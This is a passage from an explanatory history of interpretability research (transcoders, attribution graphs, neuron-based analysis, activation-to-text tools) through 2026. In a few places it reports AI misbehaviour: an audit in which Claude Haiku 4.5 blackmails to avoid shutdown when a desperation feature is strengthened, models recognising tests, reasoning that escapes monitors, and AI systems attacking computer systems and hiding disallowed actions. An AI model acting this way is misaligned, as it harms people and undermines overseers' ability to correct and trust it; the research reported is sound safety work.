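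For larger models, researchers have mostly used simpler transcoders. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs to study planning in Qwen-3, and Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, used them to trace circuits in image generators. Transcoders and attribution graphs have spread more widely than the cross-layer design. Outside Anthropic, that design has brought moderate gains on small language models, but the computing resources it needs have probably kept it from becoming the standard choice.

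### Why the model attended to "Sally"

None of these variants helped explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues had given Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, meaning that the model said "Sally" because it attended to that word. But the graph took the attention pattern as given, so it didn't explain why the model attended there.

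Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a repair. An attention head scores each earlier position by combining the residual stream at the current position (the query side) with the stream at that earlier position (the key side):

score = x_queryᵀ W_QK x_key

The matrix W_QK is fixed. If each stream vector is a sum of features, plus a bias and an error, then the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features:

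contribution of a pair = (query feature's activation) × (key feature's activation) × (d_queryᵀ W_QK d_key)

The d's are the two features' decoder directions. Listing the largest terms shows which pairs of features made the head attend to a position. The team calls this a QK attribution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query feature for expecting an aunt's name and a key feature for names of aunts and uncles together add 3 to the score for "Sally". A more general pair of features for names adds 1, for a total of 4. If "sad" scores 0, the head gives "Sally" e⁴, or about 55, times as much weight as "sad". Without the first pair, the ratio would be about 2.7.

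In Haiku, the heads that copied "Sally" combined the same two rules, attending to any name and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When the model read the first "Sally", other heads matched a feature for first names with one for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and recorded on "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt". To test this, the team removed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", but only from the input the important heads used to compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for an aunt.

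QK attributions also explained cases where the earlier graphs had given only half an answer:

- **Opposites:** Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". A few heads turn "small" into "large", and one reason they attend to "small" is a query feature for opposites. Suppressing that feature made the model predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which are closer to "small".
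- **Multiple choice:** when Haiku picks option B, its heads are looking for a feature that marks correct answers. Experiments that moved this feature from option B to another option supported that account.
- **Checking a statement:** asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku does not seem to work out the colour first and then compare. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

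For this repair, Kamath and colleagues replaced CLTs with SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer. They wanted to know which heads carried each edge, but features several layers apart can influence each other through many chains of heads. If each layer has ten heads and a path can also skip any layer, five layers allow 11⁵, or about 161,000, paths. CLTs don't solve this problem, so the team used the SAEs and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, which means each edge passes through at most one head.

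This gave up the linear connections that were the main advantage of transcoders, and researchers again had to trace a persistent concept layer by layer. The team had tried keeping the transcoders and adding a sparse replacement for attention, but errors built up across layers and error nodes dominated the graphs.

QK attributions explain each position's score but not how positions compete for a head's attention, so a researcher still has to look by hand for the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Error nodes also remained a problem, and in the multiple-choice example they hid how the model had recognised 1945 as the correct answer.

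### The right outputs by the wrong steps

If a transcoder computes the right output in a different way from the model, the graph shows the wrong mechanism without any visible gap. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, admits to having underappreciated how much the move from SAEs to transcoders changed this risk. An SAE describes what the activations contain, so its features may be inconvenient for studying the computation without being misleading about it, whereas a transcoder is meant to reproduce the computation itself and can misrepresent it.

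Olah built a small example in which this happens. A toy model outputs the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU units per input, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns this solution. Olah then made a single data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that activates on this whole point and produces the whole answer, a mechanism the toy model doesn't have.

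The sparsity penalty causes the memorising feature to form. The true mechanism needs three active features for the repeated point, while the memorising feature handles it alone, which reduces the tanh penalty from about three units to about one. Whether such features formed depended on the product of how often the point appeared and how strong the penalty was.

Suppose the memorising feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU:

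| First three inputs | True output | Output of the memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The transcoder and the model give identical outputs on the repeated point. A small change to the first input shows that their mechanisms differ, because in the model it affects only the first output. The Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference, so Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. Calculating both in full would take a lot of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors takes little and gives the same result on average. The penalty removed the memorising feature, although some other features remained slightly rotated.

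Olah described these results as preliminary and pointed out two complications. A transcoder might get around the penalty by using features that have steep slopes but are barely active. If real models use superposition, their Jacobians also contain small terms from unrelated concepts that share neurons, so a perfect match would be undesirable. The toy example also doesn't show how often real transcoders memorise text in this way.

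### Replacing features with transforms

Another proposed answer to the faithfulness problem changes the unit again. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), replace an MLP layer with a set of matrices, of which only a few are active on any token:

output = sum over t of φ(e_t · x − b_t) × U_t V_t x

Like a feature, each transform t has a direction e_t and a threshold b_t that determine when it is active. An active feature always adds the same direction to the stream, with varying strength, whereas an active transform multiplies the stream's vector by the matrix U_tV_t, so its output depends on what the vector contains. One transform could in principle replace many features, such as the separate lookup features for each pair of digits in addition.

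On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had a lower error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On the 18-layer research model, the mixtures' Jacobians matched the original layer's substantially better than the transcoders' Jacobians did, and the match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. Part of the reason is that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed the number of active features.

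These comparisons favour the mixtures somewhat, because an active transform is more complicated than an active feature. In Haiku, the transforms had ranks from 32 to 512, so ten active transforms do far more than ten active features and give a person more to understand. The team could usually tell what kind of text activated a transform, such as Spanish text, but found it harder to say what the transform did. Some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

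The transforms also have no output direction, so they can't serve as nodes in an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues intended to use SAE features as the nodes and transforms as labels on the edges. A transcoder feature both represents a concept and computes with it, and this design would divide those two jobs between SAE features and transforms. Oldfield and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a closely related design, which also outperformed transcoders on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

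Transcoders also did poorly on this measure outside Anthropic's models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, in the late layers of Gemma 3, six of DeepMind's transcoders matched the Jacobian less well than the model's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

### Do CLTs reward shortcuts?

Olah had thought there was a limit to how far a transcoder could diverge from the model, because it must match the real residual stream after each nonlinear step. That limit is looser for a CLT, whose features can read at the first layer and write to the last. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Georg Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective encourages CLTs to use this extra room to diverge.

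Their evidence starts with a network whose weights they set by hand, so they knew the true circuit. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means exactly one of two things is true. Four neurons in the first layer detect the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. They trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly.

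The PLT recovered both steps. The CLT never activated a second-layer feature. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, four of them for the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly from the first layer. Its graph would therefore show one step where the network takes two, even though the network can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron.

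The sparsity penalty favours this solution because a feature that writes to further layers adds little to it. A CLT can therefore lower its penalty by computing a later result early, even if the model computes it in stages.

The toy example is extreme because it has only 16 inputs to memorise. To look for the same tendency in a real model, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a CLT's contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, while the PLTs' contributions grew steadily with depth.

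These patterns fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. A CLT that worked as intended would also have fewer features in later layers, because it would represent a persistent concept only where the concept first appears. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate persistent feature can look identical to a shortcut.

Their case study examines how Gemma 2 2B, which has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The PLT had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no equivalent features in the CLT. The PLT graph shows the model combining general grammar with a little memorisation, while the CLT graph shows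 it only looking up the answer.

The steering results are good evidence that the verb features affect the model's output, but they don't show that the rest of the PLT graph is right. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be more accurate on this prompt.

One reader of an online version suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters mainly if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange agreed that the experiment was worth doing but replied that two models can multiply any numbers correctly by different methods, so agreement on new inputs would not prove faithfulness. Another reader thought the licence example showed only that one CLT had missed one feature. The reply was that the objective encourages CLTs to miss such features.

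A third reader had already tried the remedy the researchers considered most promising, penalising a feature separately for each layer it writes to. In CLTs for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. The result casts doubt on either the remedy or the explanation, though the reader described only a small experiment. Lange and colleagues also suggested limiting each feature to a few neighbouring layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training, but they had not tested it.

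The argument gives a general mechanism for an omission that Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged: on one prompt, the CLT left out a loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features. The evidence against CLTs is strong in the toy network and suggestive in real models. A single CLT graph is therefore not enough to show that a model skips an intermediate step.

### Sparse autoencoders stayed in use

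Anthropic continued to use SAEs to find out what a model was representing, and used CLTs mainly to trace how features affected one another. According to its June 2026 update, researchers doing safety work usually find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important active SAE features, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which reports on that model's testing, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate relevant groups of features.

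Anthropic was also still using CLT features. In May 2026, it described two that fire on the word "green" and promote words for green. Suppressing one changed Haiku's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second mostly feeds later features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. The text that activates a feature can therefore be a poor guide to what the feature does.

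The team applied the same idea to an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, the model learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several features related to desperation looked similar, but only one had connections suggesting that it would lead the model to act on desperation. Of these features, only that one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

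SAEs are also hard to use on long transcripts, because every token has its own set of active features and many of these concern only syntax or particular words. Turn-averaged SAEs are meant to avoid this problem. For a turn that gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top turn-averaged feature identified incorrect answers to such puzzles.

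Averaging also loses detail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the right turn among ten from the turn's features alone, it succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% with turn-averaged ones. But when asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time.

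## 2026: neurons return and Anthropic changes its priorities

While Anthropic's team continued to use learned features, other researchers returned to neurons, the units those features had replaced. Neurons require no additional training, and a graph built from them needs no error nodes because together they compute an MLP layer's entire output. Researchers had given them up mainly because people couldn't interpret them individually, but in 2026 several groups reported that people often can in current language models.

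### Two hundred neurons for "is" or "are"

In January, Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University tested neurons on a standard benchmark for methods that find circuits. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given the beginning of a sentence and should score a verb that agrees with the subject above one that doesn't. After "The parents", for example, "are" should score higher than "is". Some sentences include a misleading noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which calls for "does" although the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

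Each sentence has a counterpart whose subject differs in number. The researchers used 300 such pairs of each sentence type to score how much each unit contributes to the preference for the right verb. They then set all but the highest-scoring units to their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. In a second test, they set only the highest-scoring units to their average activations. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the preference should then disappear.

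Neurons had done badly in earlier tests of this kind partly because researchers had used the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the neurons' activations. The layer's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together in that vector, and nothing makes a single entry meaningful. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

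SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than that, and the rest of the gap was due to how the researchers scored the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the twin sentence to its value on the original and averages the gradient along the way. This took ten backward passes and can be imprecise in deep models. The alternative, RelP, takes one pass. Like Anthropic's local replacement model, it freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. It also replaces each neuron's nonlinear function with multiplication by the fixed number that gives the right value on that sentence.

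Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting credit twice. For example, if an activation is 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. This put neurons level with SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could also include the autoencoder's error term as a unit, which gave them an advantage. But the benchmark is narrow. Units outside the circuit keep their average activations, so they still supply whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons account for the choice between "are" and "is", which is a small part of predicting the next word.

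Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's example of the state containing Dallas, using neurons in the chat version of the same Llama model. Small sets of neurons represented single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer. A researcher can therefore see the two steps without training a transcoder.

### Neurons with two poles

Most recent open models use gated neurons, which are more complicated than ReLU neurons. A gated neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with each of two weight vectors, called the gate and the up vector. It passes the gate's dot product through a smooth version of the ReLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero, and multiplies the result by the up vector's dot product.

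| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published in October 2026 by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski of Anthropic's Fellows programme and Anthropic, shows that the two signs, or poles, also respond to almost perpendicular directions in the input. A neuron treated as one unit will therefore tend to respond to two unrelated kinds of text, even if each pole is easy to interpret.

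### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski had drawn attribution graphs for the same model from per-layer transcoders and from neurons, and noticed that many nodes in one graph closely resembled a node in the other. They then examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. For each feature, they looked for a neuron whose input and output directions both closely matched the feature's, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, the features with such a match, which they call neuron features, formed a distinct cluster.

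Neuron features are rare in the first half of a model but dominate the late layers. In the Gemma 3 models, they made up 5.9% of the late-layer dictionary at 1 billion parameters and 37.1% at 27 billion. They fire more than ten times as often as other features, so they accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. Much of the growth comes from DeepMind keeping the transcoders the same size while the models gained neurons. In the attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes for all but one transcoder.

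Neuron features are also the ones most likely to reappear when researchers train the transcoder again from a different random starting point:

| Features in the transcoder | Recur in a second run | Neuron features | Neuron features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In both the small and the large transcoder, more than nine in ten neuron features recur across runs. Among the other features, about one in eleven recurs in the small transcoder and about one in a hundred in the large one. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features recur. That is too strong for the large transcoder, where about half of the recurring features match no neuron. But the table supports the weaker conclusion that most features in a large dictionary depend on the random seed, and that those that recur largely repeat what the model's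 neurons already provide.

### Goodfire's claim that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata made the boldest case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Chris Olah on the InceptionV1 circuits. The essay withdraws the example that gave superposition its name, in which InceptionV1 appeared to hide a car signal among dog neurons. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads the car signal back out of the dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing a car there, and nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure.

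Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for making its late layers hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. In a version retrained with newer architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds. Superposition would have predicted that neurons in the smaller networks would instead combine unrelated concepts.

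Cammarata's preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% have not yet been explained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay explains most of the apparent mixtures as one concept expanding to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

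That example also shows how much the count depends on the definition of one job. A person who saw only the texts that activate the neuron, without its history, might well count two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as a single thing, and advises against relying on them too heavily.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives firmer numbers from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every token, the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) rose by only 2.9%.

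They then asked what the remaining strong activations do. For each neuron they traced which earlier components drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the resulting small circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effect far outweighed the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model that read the description could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
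- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description restored 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Anthropic's sorting test was fairly easy because it required only telling texts that activate a neuron from random ones. The simulation test is harder to pass by luck because it requires predicting the right activation strength on each token, but its result covers only the high end of each neuron's range.

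### Looking at what a neuron adds

Most assessments of neurons start with the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on 23 November as part of the Anthropic Fellows programme, looked at their effect on the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by these inputs, it is as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, but it promotes the same output, "John", in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention that name.

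Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, a tool described below that turns a vector into a list of words. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron whose positive and negative poles mean different things doesn't count, since it adds only one of the two at a time. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This somewhat weakens an argument for crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which let a feature's direction change with depth.

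Facts remained spread across neurons, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a person could still understand how the model recalled the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested practical uses of neurons in open models. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods. Simple classifiers had also outperformed SAE features at detection, but using neurons doesn't require training a dictionary.

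### Why neurons lost in 2025

Ameisen and colleagues found in March 2025 that thresholding neurons enough to make them interpretable damaged the model much more than using transcoder features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski later repeated the measurement on Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons on each token, and got the same result. The pruned layer's output matched the original output less closely than a constant average would have, and the model's predictions changed a great deal.

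Shabalin and Piotrowski repaired most of the damage to the predictions by training just one matrix per layer to adjust the pruned output before it entered the residual stream. In several models, this correction kept the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, but the reconstruction error remained substantially higher. Adding more trained terms reduced the error without improving the predictions, so some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct seems not to affect the model's behaviour.

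This comparison gives neurons one advantage, because the correcting matrix was trained partly on the divergence between the two models' predictions, the same measure on which neurons then won. One could equally fairly say that neurons also need a little training.

Neurons can do badly in Ameisen and colleagues' 2025 comparison and well in Arora and colleagues' work because the two groups wanted different things from them. Ameisen and colleagues wanted a few units to replace the MLP layers on any text, while Arora and colleagues wanted the units that decide one choice, with the rest of the network still running at its average. The distinction between activations and outputs made a 100-fold difference on the subject–verb benchmark, but it can't explain the 2025 loss because Ameisen and colleagues had already used activations. The choice between RelP and integrated gradients can't explain it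 either, because comparing how well thresholded neurons stand in for a layer involves no attribution.

Researchers also disagree about which part of a neuron's activation range to judge. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the sorting test when it used only the examples that activate a unit most strongly, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably when the examples came from the whole range. Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings of 2023, in which neurons did badly, had also covered the whole range.

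Tigges and colleagues reply, in effect, that weak activations hardly matter. In their tests, neurons had most of their influence on later layers when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that holds generally, a rating that gives every activation level equal weight underrates neurons.

The models have also changed. The 2023 ratings came from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, while the 2026 studies used much larger models with gated neurons and counted each neuron's two poles separately. Larger models have more neurons to divide their concepts among. Mixture-of-experts models have even more, and Goodfire's main sparsity figure comes from one.

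### How many neurons per token

The sharpest objection to Goodfire's figure came on 28 November in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the research group inneratom-ai (2026). The group allowed each of 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep on every token to stay within that limit. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so a person would have to account for more neurons in the larger models.

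| Family | Model sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token. This figure isn't directly comparable to the neuron counts, because the transcoder left a fifth of the MLP output unexplained and wasn't held to a 2.9% budget. Even so, a gap of about a thousandfold matters to anyone who wants to read everything a model does on a token. Neurons are easy to obtain, but reading them takes more of a person's attention, which the sparsity penalty was meant to save.

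The group also questioned Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the share of neurons it kept. The model has one expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also account for some of the expert neurons' selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm in place of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. It plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

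This is compatible with the finding that a few hundred neurons can control one behaviour. But it counts against describing whole models as "already clean", since a list of 286,000 parts per token is very long even if each part is legible.

### Where neurons remain hard to read

Neurons are weaker in the early layers and on rare, specific concepts. Few transcoder features in the early layers match a neuron, possibly because early neurons are more polysemantic and so make poor targets for a sparse dictionary. To test rare concepts, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each. The neurons had a mean score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. But in the text that activated each unit most strongly, the transcoder feature fired on the intended phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, and the neuron for almost none. A neuron can evidently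 help to classify a phrase without representing it. In Google's Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases, so the shortfall may shrink as models gain neurons.

Graphs of neurons also explain less of the path from input to output. At 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, although another common kind of transcoder did not. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a category that Cammarata puts at a few per cent at most.

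Not all of Anthropic's researchers had accepted the return to neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still starts from the premise that neurons are polysemantic. They trained a new one-layer transformer and broke it down into direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and output scores, to separate the useful weights from those that only interfere. They say they hope to read a network the way one reads a computer program. They point out that even a perfect set of features would have interference weights. Going back to neurons doesn't remove that problem, because neurons write to the same residual stream.

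### Describing activations in words

Two of Anthropic's newer tools give up on dividing the model into parts. They take a vector from the residual stream and return text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder in May. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation vector and tries to rebuild it, but it uses a passage of English instead of a list of features. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation vector replaces one token's embedding, and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, has only the model's layers up to the one under study. It reads only the description and outputs a vector, and the loss is the squared distance from the original vector. The reconstructor is trained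 by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Both are first trained on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. A further penalty helps keep the descriptions readable.

After the initial training on summaries, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. The descriptions can express things that a dictionary has no feature for, and nobody has to work out what a feature means from its examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated Anthropic's rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the line about the carrot, the description mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor,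 and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended its next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the descriptions have a loose causal connection to the output.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In an audit, the descriptions suggested that the model had identified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

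Fluent descriptions are also easy to believe when they are wrong. They sometimes make checkably false claims about the input, such as naming a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even then, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. An outside test of the method, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, does not call even an implausible description false, because nobody can rule out that the model was representing it.

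The second tool, the Jacobian lens, comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. It asks which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For a layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream h at one position would change the final layer's stream at that position and every later one. They average these effects, which form a matrix of derivatives, over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

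J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, normalises the result, and applies the model's unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for every token. The output is a ranked list of words. Derivatives from a single prompt would mix the concept with how the model uses it in that prompt, and averaging across prompts is meant to remove this effect.

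When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. At intermediate layers, the lens listed "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens doesn't require training a dictionary, but it can only list concepts that have a single-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. In October, Anthropic described an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and combines them with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings.

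According to the July paper, most of what a model represents lies outside what the lens can express in words. Neither tool shows how one step of a computation leads to the next, as attribution graphs were meant to. Both are useful for finding out what a model was representing at a particular moment in a worrying transcript.

### The priorities statement

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team "have shifted substantially" over the previous year. The team's main focus had been a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

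Researchers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but this is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that tools that inspect activations directly have become more urgent. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators need to establish what the model was representing when it acted and what led it to act that way, and the interpretability team has put much of its recent effort into such cases.

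Lindsey's argument requires only that decomposition is slow, not that it is mistaken or has failed. The horizon of 6 to 18 months implies a judgement that a complete account of a model's parts won't arrive in time to help.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar turn a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's move over the preceding year from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team would work directly on problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well, choose those where it has a comparative advantage, and judge its progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested as an influence.

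Failure was a more explicit reason for the change at DeepMind, where the team had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority in March 2025 after its negative result on detecting harmful prompts.

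## Refinement or churn: the tests applied

By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both stopped treating the full decomposition of language models as their main goal. That could mean the programme had failed or only that it was slow, and the earlier changes of unit can be read either way too. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how to tell such cases apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*, Thomas Kuhn put consensus first, Imre Lakatos put novel predictions first, and Larry Laudan put solved problems first.

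### Three ways to judge a changing science

Lakatos set out his test in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). It applies to research programmes, which are series of theories that share a hard core of claims. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the auxiliary hypotheses around it, which Lakatos calls the protective belt. He imagines a planet that strays slightly from the path predicted by Newton's theory. A Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on the first. If no telescope finds it, the Newtonian can propose that a cloud of dust is hiding it, and a satellite can look for the cloud.

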